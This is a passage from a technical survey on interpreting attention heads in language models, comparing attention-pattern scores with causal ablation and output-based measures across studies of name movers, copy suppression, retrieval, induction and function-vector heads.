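Recent tests on large language models, such as those by Feucht and colleagues on copying and Maka and colleagues on translation, show at best a partial link between a head's attention and its effect. Both tests intervene on heads and leave the prompt unchanged, so they don't measure how well attention predicts the effect of removing part of the context.

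One can test whether attention weights explain a prediction by dividing a prompt into passages, adding up the attention each receives from the position that produces the answer, and comparing the totals with the fall in the answer's log-probability when each passage is removed. A passage may score highly only because it contains an attention sink, such as a line break, so sinks need separate treatment. Longer passages also collect more attention, so the test needs passage length as a baseline. If two passages state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, so the test should also remove both together. Replacing a passage with unrelated text of the same length, instead of deleting it, keeps the other tokens in place and makes the altered prompt less unusual.

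## Checking what a head writes, as well as where it reads

A head's attention pattern is only a partial guide to its effect, partly because the pattern contains no information about the OV circuit. This matters even for the simplest types of head. In the model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines, the heads involved in attending to the previous token write largely to different parts of the residual stream, with an overlap close to that of a random baseline. Later layers may therefore receive quite different information from heads with the same label. In GPT-2 small, some heads that attend to the same word push the prediction in opposite directions.

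### Name movers and negative name movers

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is the name that has occurred only once. They measured success as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over many such sentences.

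To find the heads that affect this difference directly, they used a method called path patching:

1. Run the model on the sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, recording every head's output on both.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, replacing one head's output at the last position with its output from the other version. Hold all other heads at their original outputs.
3. Measure the change in the logit difference.

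The other heads are frozen, so replacing one head's output can't affect the logits through them. Replacing the output of heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (head 0 in layer 10) lowered the logit difference considerably, so these heads normally push towards "Mary", the correct name. Replacing the output of 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so they normally push against "Mary". Wang and colleagues call the first three name movers and the other two negative name movers. All five attend from the last position to "Mary", so a pattern score for attention to the correct name would put them all in one class.

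The weights confirm the difference. To simulate a head that attends only to a given name, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at that name after the first feed-forward network and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name has one of the five highest logits. It was above 95 per cent for all three name movers and below 20 per cent for an average head. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of the OV matrix, so a high score means the head lowers the logit of the name it attends to. These heads scored 98 per cent, against 12 per cent for an average head.

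Attention still indicated the size of the effect. The more a name mover attended to a name, the further its output pointed towards that name, with a correlation above 0.81. In a negative name mover, more attention to a name means a lower logit for that name.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found the same signs with a different intervention, which copies one head's activation from an intact prompt into a corrupted one. Head 9.9 restored 102 per cent of the logit difference lost to the corruption, and 10.7 restored −54 per cent. The paper calls the negative value the signature of a "backup name mover", but it fits a negative name mover. Wang and colleagues use "backup name mover" for a head that takes over the copying when the main name movers are gone.

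### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data, and found a more general role:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
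2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

The head's attention therefore depends on the token the model is about to predict. To test this, McDougall and colleagues computed raw attention scores from the weights. They used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a residual stream that predicts that token, and the first feed-forward network's output for every token in the vocabulary as the keys. For 95.72 per cent of tokens, the predicted token itself had the highest score. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current token instead of a prediction, so the head is not simply a duplicate-token head.

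The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of the token the head attends to. For 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. On real text, where a position also contains information about other tokens, this was true in 78.24 per cent of the cases in which the head attended strongly.

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from the head's direct effect on the logits except copy suppression. They kept only the contributions from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of these only the part that lowered the token's own logit. If D is the average KL divergence between the predictions of the intact and the altered model, then

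effect explained = 1 − D(keeping only copy suppression) / D(removing the whole direct effect)

Restricting both the attended tokens and the output preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's effect. Restricting only the attended tokens preserved 95.2 per cent, and restricting only the output preserved 81.1 per cent, so most of the unexplained part concerns what the head writes. This is unusually thorough evidence for a head's role across ordinary text, but it doesn't explain why the head forms. Removing the head's direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident, though McDougall and colleagues note that this may be a by-product.

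On repeated random tokens, a copy-suppression head can have the same attention pattern as an induction head. In "lamp seven coil rust lamp seven", earlier heads in GPT-2 small predict "coil" at the second "seven". Head L10H7 then attends to "coil", as an induction head would, but lowers the logit for "coil". In the scores given earlier, L10H7 ranks tenth for induction with 0.367, which is above the threshold of 0.3 that some studies use. A study that used the attention score alone could therefore count it as an induction head, although McDougall and colleagues found that it suppresses the repeated token more strongly than any other head in the model.

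Copy suppression also makes ablations harder to interpret. If a researcher removes the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads to this effect. Backup name movers also compensate, by attending more to the name once the name movers stop copying it.

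### Induction heads that mark a repeated name

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are among GPT-2 small's five strongest induction heads by prefix matching, and Wang and colleagues found that both raise the logit of the next token on repeated random sequences. In the sentence about Mary and John, they attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John", as induction heads should. But predicting another "went" would not help the model predict who receives the drink.

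Wang and colleagues found that later heads use the output of heads 5.5 and 6.9 as a sign that the name is repeated and a pointer to its first occurrence. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend from the last position to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and pick up this information. They write it into the queries of the name movers, which then attend to "Mary" instead of "John".

To test what the signal contains, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction heads and two duplicate-token heads with outputs from other sentences. When the repeated name first appeared in the other place in those sentences, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by altering the four later heads directly. When only the names differed, it fell by less than 8 per cent of that drop. The outputs' effect therefore depends on where the repeated name first appeared,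 and hardly at all on which name it was. The duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" itself instead of the token after it, so heads with different attention patterns contribute to the same signal.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which breaks the outputs of attention layers down into interpretable features, found that the signal indicates whether the repeated name came before or after the "and" between the names. Wang and colleagues had expected it to depend mainly on the distance between the two occurrences of the name. The paper replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from prompts that shared little except the name's position relative to "and". The model kept 93 per cent of its logit difference, relative to a model without those outputs.

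This may be closer to ordinary induction than it appears. An induction head at the second "John" attends to the token after the first "John", which is "and" in "John and Mary went" and "went" in "Mary and John went". An output that reflects the attended token would be enough to tell the two orders apart, although later heads use it for something other than predicting that token. A copying score can't reveal this use, because both heads copy on random tokens. Wang and colleagues found it by patching the paths from these heads to the later ones.

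### Scoring retrieval heads by their output

A retrieval head brings information from a long context to the position where the model needs it. Researchers usually look for such heads by hiding a short passage, the "needle", in a long text and asking the model a question about it. The standard method, from Wu and colleagues, credits a head when its most-attended token lies in the needle and matches the token the model produces. This method works only if the model copies its answer from the needle. On NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions require the model to understand the needle, the top head's score falls from 0.97 to 0.03.

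Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, propose a score called LOCOS that measures the head's output instead:

1. For a correct answer token y, compute how much the head adds to its logit from each position j:

φ(j) = u_y · A(i,j) W_O v_j

where u_y is the row of the unembedding matrix for y.

2. Add up φ over the needle, and subtract the average total for an equally long stretch of the remaining text.
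3. Average the result over all correct answer tokens in the trials that the model answers well enough.

Suppose a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000 contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit, and the other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3. An average stretch of 12 other tokens contributes 58.3 × 12 / 2,988 = 0.23, so the score is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47.

Gema and colleagues illustrate how LOCOS differs from attention scores with two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". The first has an attention weight of 0.30, but its output is at right angles to the direction for "Yuki", so it contributes about zero to that answer. The second has a weight of 0.08 and contributes 1.3. Attention alone selects the first head, while LOCOS selects the second. These numbers are illustrative, so evidence for LOCOS has to come from ablations.

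Gema and colleagues ablated the selected heads by replacing each head's queries with its average query, so that the head could no longer select positions based on the question. The table gives ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, for Qwen3-8B on NoLiMa. The intact model scored 0.401, and ablating random heads gave scores between 0.358 and 0.402.

| Ranking used to select heads | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
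|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Attention to the needle minus attention elsewhere | – | 0.148 |
| Token matching, scored on a literal task | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Token matching, scored on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Comparing 0.000 with 0.292, the result of the best earlier attention-based method, overstates how much the head's output matters. The second row is a control that uses the LOCOS formula with the attention weight in place of φ(j). It doesn't use what the head writes, but it still gets about halfway from 0.292 to zero by dropping the requirement that the attended token match the answer.

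Results for the control varied between models. With 50 heads ablated, Qwen3-32B scored 0.077 when the heads were selected with LOCOS and 0.346 when they were selected with the control, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B gave similar results with both. The control did better on Gemma-3-27B, where ablating its top 20 heads reduced the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Gema and colleagues tried to correct LOCOS for the effect of later layers on a head's output. This closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads but made the selection of the top few worse. They conclude that including the output mainly makes the selection more reliable across models.

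If heads are chosen because they raise the answer's logit, showing that their removal hurts the answer may be circular. Gema and colleagues therefore also ablated the heads with the most negative scores and found no damage. They interpret these as heads that support the answer mostly from outside the needle. But by their own analysis, a head that attends to the needle and lowers the answer's logit also gets a negative score, and removing such a head should help retrieval. The control would be more convincing if it separated these two kinds of head.

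Results on other tasks are better evidence. Ablating the same 50 heads reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions about long texts, from 0.55 to 0.08. Accuracy on factual recall and arithmetic, which need no retrieval from the context, stayed near its original level. On MuSiQue too, the best method depended on the model. In both Gemma models and in OLMo, ablating the heads selected by token matching on the literal task reduced accuracy more.

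Researchers still use scores based only on attention. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, measures the attention from a question to the evidence and subtracts the attention from an uninformative question to the same evidence. This removes attention that doesn't depend on the question, but the score still doesn't measure what the head writes.

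*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranks heads in similar models by both criteria. "Pointer" heads are those that attend most to the image containing the answer, and "writer" heads are chosen by their output. The two sets overlap but differ, and the models' performance is most sensitive to the heads in both. Requiring a head to pass both tests therefore seems better than using one score in place of the other.

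### Content that an earlier head wrote

What a head reads can also be hard to guess from its attention pattern. Luger and colleagues examined a middle-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends mainly between the names of places, people and teams. In one text, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

In one sentence written to probe the head, it attended from "Europe" to "Zambia", the only country in a list that wasn't European. Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. The researchers call this same-set suppression. It reduces the head's attention to members of the same set, whereas copy suppression reduces a token's logit.

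The weights show how the head does this. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the average falls to −0.47. For cities in other countries it is about zero, so those cities receive higher raw attention scores.

The text with the puzzling "a" was about a trip to Zambia and had already mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian non-profit. Luger and colleagues found an earlier head that attended from "a" to that name and wrote features for Zambia at the position of "a". The later head was therefore comparing Ivory Coast with Zambia, although neither "a" nor the words around it relate to a country.

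When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10. The median weight for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so most of the fall occurs even when the new country is not Zambia. The experiment supports same-set suppression, since "Zambia" and "Lusaka" reduced attention well below that median, but something else about "Ivory Coast" must account for much of the original 0.87. Luger and colleagues say they understand only part of what the head does.

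### Checking the output

The copying score takes the least compute of the tests, because it needs only the weights and some token vectors. It should detect suppression as well as copying. Olsson and colleagues' version sets negative effects to zero, so it can't distinguish a head that lowers the attended token's logit slightly from one that lowers it strongly. Computing Wang and colleagues' copy score twice, once with the OV matrix and once with its negative, solves this problem. Neither version detects a head that attends to "Paris" and writes "France".

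The direct effect on the logits covers such cases, because it measures the output against the answer instead of the attended token. If a is the correct answer and b a plausible wrong one, the effect of a head at the answering position i is

direct effect = (u_a − u_b) · Σ_j A(i,j) W_O v_j

Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.20 on "John", and would add 5 to either name's logit if it attended only to that name. Its direct effect on the logit difference (Mary minus John) is 5 × 0.60 − 5 × 0.20 = 2. A negative name mover with the same attention pattern and the opposite output has an effect of −2.

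The final results need to include the sign of each head's effect. A ranking by absolute size would list these two heads together, and a search for heads that support the answer would miss the second. The sign is also worth checking on individual inputs, because positive and negative effects can cancel in an average.

A head's direct effect leaves out whatever later layers do with its output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found heads in a four-layer model that consistently erase what earlier heads write. An earlier head can therefore appear to support an answer even though much of its contribution never reaches the logits. The measure can also miss heads that affect the answer only through later layers. Gema and colleagues compared the top ten heads by LOCOS with the top ten by activation patching and found only two in common for Qwen3-8B and three for Gemma-3-12B.

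A head with a direct effect near zero may therefore still matter. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 influence the choice between "Mary" and "John" from a position several tokens before the answer, so a direct-effect score measured at the last position would not detect them. Path patching into the queries, keys and values of later heads can find this kind of influence.

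## Comparing pattern scores with causal effects

If a head does the job its label implies, removing it or disturbing its attention pattern should make the model worse at that job. Researchers have run this test mostly on induction heads. The results range from near-perfect agreement between pattern scores and causal effects in two-layer models to a larger model that becomes more accurate when some high-scoring heads are removed.

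### Replacing the pattern

One test keeps the head in the model but forces it to use the pattern of a perfect head of its type.

1. Measure the model's loss when it is intact and when the head is removed.
2. Put the head back, overwrite its attention weights with the idealised pattern, leave its value vectors alone and measure the loss again.
3. Compute the share of the damage that the idealised pattern repairs:

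recovered = (L_removed − L_replaced) / (L_removed − L_intact)

If the loss is 3.00 with the model intact, 3.20 without the head and 3.07 with the idealised pattern, the pattern recovers 0.13 / 0.20 = 65 per cent of the head's effect on the loss.

In the Redwood Research replication described earlier, the idealised pattern recovered 99 per cent for a previous-token head but only about 65 per cent for an induction head. A previous-token score therefore covers nearly everything that mattered about the previous-token head's pattern, while a prefix-matching score misses about a third of what mattered about the induction head's. Including matches on two preceding tokens raised the induction head's figure to about 75 per cent. Saanum (2025) likewise finds that some induction heads use the tokens before the match to choose which earlier successor to attend to.

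The recovered share doesn't measure how much the model's performance depends on the head. A pattern could recover 99 per cent of a loss difference of 0.001, so a report should give the loss difference as well as the share.

### Causal scrubbing of induction heads

Redwood Research also tested how induction heads in one such model choose where to attend. The method, causal scrubbing, starts from a hypothesis about which parts of a computation matter. The researcher then feeds activations from an unrelated text into every other part. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should hardly change.

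They restricted the test to tokens after which induction tends to help. Running the induction heads on an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They then tested the standard account of induction one input to the heads at a time, and measured how much of this 0.053 increase each version recovered.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Values depend only on the attended token's embedding | 90 |
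| Keys depend only on the previous-token head, reading exactly one position back | 79 |
| Queries depend only on the current token's embedding | 51 |
| All three together | 35 |

The heads had the expected attention pattern, but the textbook mechanism accounted for only about a third of their effect. The share explained rose to 62 per cent after the researchers added the average contribution of the other first-layer heads to the hypothesis, and to 76 per cent after they let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens.

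The researchers next examined three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. Treating these heads as attending only to the current token raised the recovered share to 86 per cent. In this model's first layer, all copies of a token have the same value vector, because position information enters only the queries and keys. A head therefore writes the same output whether it attends to an earlier copy or to the current token. A duplicate-token score and a self-attention score would classify such a head differently, although the difference does not affect its output.

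The previous-token head also did not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the tokenizer splits the apostrophe into two tokens, "ve" attended to "I" instead of the token just before it. Such exceptions barely change an average score, but they accounted for part of the loss that the hypothesis about keys failed to recover.

### Ablating the highest-scoring heads

The experiments above used small models. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova tested whether prefix-matching scores identify important heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They removed the top-scoring 1 and 3 per cent of heads, which is about 10 and 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average over 500 long samples of English text. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads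 from the same layers.

Their main tasks require the model to learn a rule from examples in the prompt. In one, four-letter sequences like "X H X H" are labelled "Foo" and random sequences are labelled "Bar". In another, "Foo" marks a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" marks a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The prompt contains ten labelled examples, and the model has to label an eleventh. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

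Crosbie and Shutova also ran a narrower intervention that left the heads in place but stopped them from using the induction pattern. For each token, they set the raw attention scores to minus infinity on every position that followed an earlier token of the same category. For example, at the colon before the missing label, the heads could no longer attend to the labels that followed earlier colons. The table gives accuracy with ten examples.

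| Model, task and share of heads | Intact | Heads removed | Pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters, 1% | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama, repeated letters, 3% | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, 1% | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, 3% | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters, 1% | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
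| InternLM2, repeated letters, 3% | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |

With all its heads intact, Llama's accuracy on repeated letters is 41.3 points above guessing. It loses 31.6 of those points when the top 1 per cent of heads are removed, and 5.4 when random heads are removed. This is strong evidence that a score from random tokens can pick out heads that matter on a quite different task. But the size of the effect depends on the task, since removing the same ten or so heads lowers accuracy on word pairs by only 3.2 points.

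The blocking results are harder to interpret. In Llama, blocking the pattern did most of the damage that removing the heads did, so the heads evidently depend on attending to the blocked positions. But blocking hides both right and wrong labels, so it doesn't test whether the heads select the label of a matching example. In InternLM2, blocking did more damage than removal. Crosbie and Shutova interpret this as evidence that the heads depend on the pattern. Another possibility is that the heads produce misleading output because softmax moves the blocked weight to other positions, whereas a removed head contributes only a constant average. Blocking other positions that had received as much attention would help distinguish the two explanations.

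They also measured how much the model gained from ten examples, compared with none, on ordinary language tasks. In judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1 per cent of heads cut Llama's gain by 63.8 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for random heads. In detecting hate speech, removing the top heads did not do clearly more damage than removing random ones.

Crosbie and Shutova note that they identified the heads by behaviour and did not verify the mechanism.

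### Function-vector heads

Many of the heads that rank high on prefix matching also contribute to few-shot learning in another way. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as "give the opposite", that a model builds from the examples in its prompt. Adding the vector to the model's computation on a prompt without examples can make it perform the task. The heads that supply this vector are function-vector heads, and researchers identify them by their effect instead of their attention:

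1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, each with ten correct examples, and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output set to the average from step 1, and measure the rise in the probability of the correct answer.

The mean rise over many tasks is the head's function-vector score. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the top 2 per cent of heads on this score (function-vector heads) with the top 2 per cent on the induction score (induction heads) in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5 to 15 per cent in the others. The scores were still related. In most models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th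 percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

Removing the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. But removing those with the highest function-vector scores reduced it further, especially in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the ablations while keeping the heads that ranked in the top 2 per cent on the other score. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. They conclude that earlier studies had attributed the effects of heads with both properties to induction.

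This comparison favours function-vector heads because their score already measures an effect on few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt selected the heads on 26 tasks and tested them on 19 others, so the heads were not fitted to the test tasks. But the function-vector ranking still comes from interventions on few-shot prompts, while the induction ranking comes from attention on random tokens, so one would expect the first to predict few-shot accuracy better. The comparison also spared heads with both properties, so it does not show how those heads work. Some of them may find the relevant examples through the induction pattern.

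The two studies also use different kinds of task. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the correct label always appears in the prompt, so a head that copies labels can help. Yin and Steinhardt say the target answer is absent from the prompt. If so, a head that only copies tokens has nothing useful to copy, and its prefix-matching score is the wrong measure to compare with accuracy.

The ranking of induction heads and function-vector heads can reverse depending on how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. By that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. Anyone who claims that induction heads "drive in-context learning" therefore needs to specify which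 measure they mean.

### One task, three models

Two single-author preprints from June 2026 extend the comparison to other types of head. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested three models with about a billion active parameters on four tasks. One task, which Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small, was to complete "John gave a drink to" with the right name. Xu selected groups of heads by attention pattern, removed each group and recorded the change in accuracy in percentage points.

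| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five heads that attend most selectively to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Five heads that attend most to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models rank the correct name above the incorrect one on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but each depends most on a different type of head. So a label established in one model is weak evidence about which heads matter in another.

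One head in Pythia attended about 20 times as much to the correct name as to the repeated one, a higher ratio than any head reached in the other two models. Yet removing it along with the next four raised accuracy by 7 points, when the expected effect was a drop. Xu's explanation is that earlier layers have already determined the answer and these heads merely attend to it.

That explanation is incomplete. When Xu removed these five heads together with the five that attend to the repeated name, accuracy fell by 53 points, compared with 33 when only the second group was removed. Removing both groups also lowered the average logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47, so the model gave the wrong name the higher logit on average. The first group seems to matter once the second is gone, as backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. When a model has backup heads, removing one high-scoring group can have no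 effect even if that group contributes.

Accuracy can also fail to reveal an effect. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name barely changed accuracy but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The correct name usually still had the higher logit, but by a much smaller margin.

Xu's main claim is that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share the same main causal pattern at a comparable strength. This is hard to reconcile with the results on a task that asks which city a named person lives in, where removing previous-token heads had the largest effect in both OLMo and OLMoE. Accuracy fell by 32.0 points from 79.0 per cent in OLMo and by 37.6 points from 91.0 per cent in OLMoE, so each model lost about 41 per cent of its correct answers. The name task is better evidence than the city task that models differ.

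On the city task in Pythia, removing the five heads selected for attending to the correct city raised accuracy from 49.0 to 86.4 per cent. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token, and Xu suggests that they add a sink-related signal that interferes with the answer. The five heads also attend to the wrong city nearly as much as to the correct one, so they may be promoting both. When first-token heads were excluded from the selection, removing the selected heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 16.2 points. In OLMo, the same filter excluded the heads that mattered, and removing the heads it kept changed accuracy by less than a point.

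### Heads that lose the pattern and keep the effect

A low score can be as misleading as a high one. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed the same three models through training and screened every head for induction at up to ten checkpoints. Of the heads that passed either when induction first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third passed at both points. Xu then removed some of the heads that had lost the pattern and compared the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers.

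The effect of removing heads depended on what they had become. Three heads in Pythia had turned into attention sinks. Removing them lowered the score on an induction test by 10.2 points when the circuit first formed, but did not lower it by the end of training. In OLMoE, the induction selectivity of head 1 in layer 6 fell from 156 to 1, but removing the head still lowered the score by 3.1 points at the end of training. The intact model gets only 4 to 5 per cent of these answers right, so it loses most of its ability, though this result is based on few correct predictions.

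That head had become a duplicate-token head. Removing another duplicate-token head in OLMoE, whose induction selectivity never exceeded 1, caused a drop of 3.2 points, compared with an average of 0.5 for random heads. Xu concludes that detecting the earlier occurrence is one step of induction and that the induction score misses heads that perform this step.

The ablations show that the model's performance on the test depends on these heads, but not how they contribute to induction. The standard two-layer account of induction doesn't include a duplicate-token head. In OLMoE, a duplicate-token head might pass the position of the first occurrence to a later head, which could then attend to the next position. Patching the path from the duplicate-token head's output to the later head's queries would test this. More generally, a score for the last step of a circuit can't identify the heads that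 perform earlier steps, even when those heads are necessary.

Yin and Steinhardt saw a different change during training. Many function-vector heads, including head 17 of layer 8 in Pythia 6.9B, had high induction scores early on that fell as their function-vector scores rose. They saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction makes it easier to learn the more complex mechanism that later replaces it. A head that no longer passes an induction screen may have stopped contributing, moved to another step of the same circuit, or taken on a different role in few-shot learning.

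### Many patterns for one function

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect a fixed relation between pattern and function. In *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*, Wen and colleagues (2023) studied bounded bracket languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several kinds up to a maximum depth. After "( [ ]", the model has to know that ")" may come next and "]" may not. They prove that a transformer can solve this task while the attention pattern of a layer is nearly arbitrary, even though one might expect a head to attend to the last bracket that is still open.

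A simple construction shows how this is possible. Suppose the first layer has marked each bracket with its kind and depth.

1. In the next layer, give every opening bracket a vector u that depends on its kind and depth, and give its matching closing bracket −u.
2. If the head attends equally to all brackets, each matched pair cancels. What remains is the sum of the vectors for brackets that are still open, and this determines which closing bracket may come next.
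3. Now choose any positive weight w for each combination of bracket and depth, and divide the corresponding value vector by w. Each product of weight and value is the same as before, apart from a common factor that softmax introduces to make the weights sum to one.
4. Layer normalisation can remove that common factor, so the output still identifies the open brackets.

For a single pair "( )", a head with equal attention weights and values of 1 and −1 outputs 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. A second head with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 0.25 and −1 outputs 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0. The second head attends mostly to a bracket that is already closed, but its output is the same.

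Wen and colleagues also found that ordinary training produces very different solutions. A low score on the expected pattern therefore doesn't show that a layer plays no part in the task, and the pattern alone doesn't determine which algorithm the layer carries out. Their finding applies to comparisons between models with different value vectors. Within a single trained model the value vectors are fixed, and changing the pattern may well ruin the output.

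### A minimal test with matched random heads

A researcher who wants to claim that a model depends on its high-scoring heads can test this with a modest number of runs.

1. Select k heads by pattern score on diagnostic inputs, and fix the selection before looking at any task.
2. Choose a task that should need the behaviour and a control task that should not. For induction heads, these could be continuing a repeated list and recalling facts without examples.
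3. Replace the outputs of all k heads with their averages. Record the fall in the logit difference or the log-probability of the correct answer, as well as the fall in accuracy.
4. Draw at least 19 random sets of k heads with the same number from each layer, leaving out the selected heads and those that narrowly missed selection. Ablate each set in the same way.
5. Remove the selected heads one at a time as well as together.
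6. Block the selected heads from attending to their target positions, and compare this with blocking other positions that receive about as much attention.

Suppose the logit difference falls from 3.0 to 1.2 when the selected heads are removed, and the largest fall from removing any random set is 0.7. With 19 random sets, the formula given earlier yields a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. With the ten sets that Xu drew per comparison, the p-value can't be below 1/11, about 0.09. If the fall on the control task is 0.2, and removing random sets causes a similar fall there, the model's dependence on the selected heads is specific to the first task. That dependence may still not extend to other inputs, where the same heads can have other roles.

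The size of the effect is better expressed as a difference from the random sets than as a ratio. Xu reports a ratio of 34 for the heads that attend to the correct name in OLMoE, because removing them caused a drop of 18 points, while removing random sets caused an average drop of only 0.5. The ratio for the heads that attend to the repeated name in Pythia is 7.4. But the random results had a standard deviation of 5.1 points in OLMoE and 7.3 in Pythia, so the results for the selected heads were 3.4 and 3.9 standard deviations from the random average. The Pythia result is therefore slightly clearer, despite its smaller ratio.

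Removing heads both singly and together guards against different errors. If a group contains some heads that help and others that hurt, as the heads selected for the city task in OLMo did, their effects partly cancel when the whole group is removed. Removing one head at a time can miss heads that back each other up. The effects of single removals also don't reliably add up to the effect of removing the group. In Pythia, removing any one of the five heads for the city task raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, which would total at least 65 points, but removing all five raised it by 37.

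If removing the selected heads has no measurable effect, the next step is to remove them together with the most likely backups, such as other heads that contribute to the same answer. The same test can also compare rankings, for example prefix matching and an output-based score like LOCOS, as long as each ranking selects the same number of heads.

Matching by layer works poorly in the first layer. When Xu removed five first-layer heads from OLMo on a task of continuing sequences such as the days of the week, accuracy fell by 80.5 points, but removing random sets from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. Nearly any five heads there are important, so the test can't show that the selected ones have a special role. Matching is also harder when layers are small. Pythia 1B has eight heads per layer, so selecting five leaves only three for the control,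 and the rest have to come from neighbouring layers.

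## Finding heads whose role changes with context

A head that clearly contributes to one task may do nothing on other text, or do something unrelated. A single average can hide this. If one head puts 0.9 of its attention on its target in a fifth of the inputs and none in the rest, and another puts 0.18 there every time, both have a pattern score of 0.18. Their standard deviations across inputs differ, at 0.36 for the first and zero for the second. The first head's score also depends on the mix of texts. If it attends to its target only in code, and the share of code in the test set rises from a fifth to a half, its score rises from 0.18 to 0.45.

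A wide spread shows that a head sometimes attends elsewhere, but not where. We need several scores for each kind of text to find that out, as in this invented example.

| Text | Induction | Previous token | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Repetitive lists | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

On each kind of text, this head does one thing most of the time, but none of its average scores across all the texts stands out. A rule that picks the highest average would label it a first-token head.

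### A head with at least three functions

Researchers have measured changes of role in most detail for head 1.4 of a four-layer attention-only model. They had already seen it attend to recent tokens in one part of a prompt and do induction in another. To find out what it does elsewhere, they collected about five million rows of its attention pattern from 5,000 samples of the model's training data (web text and code). They then automatically assigned a row to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95 per cent of the row's attention.

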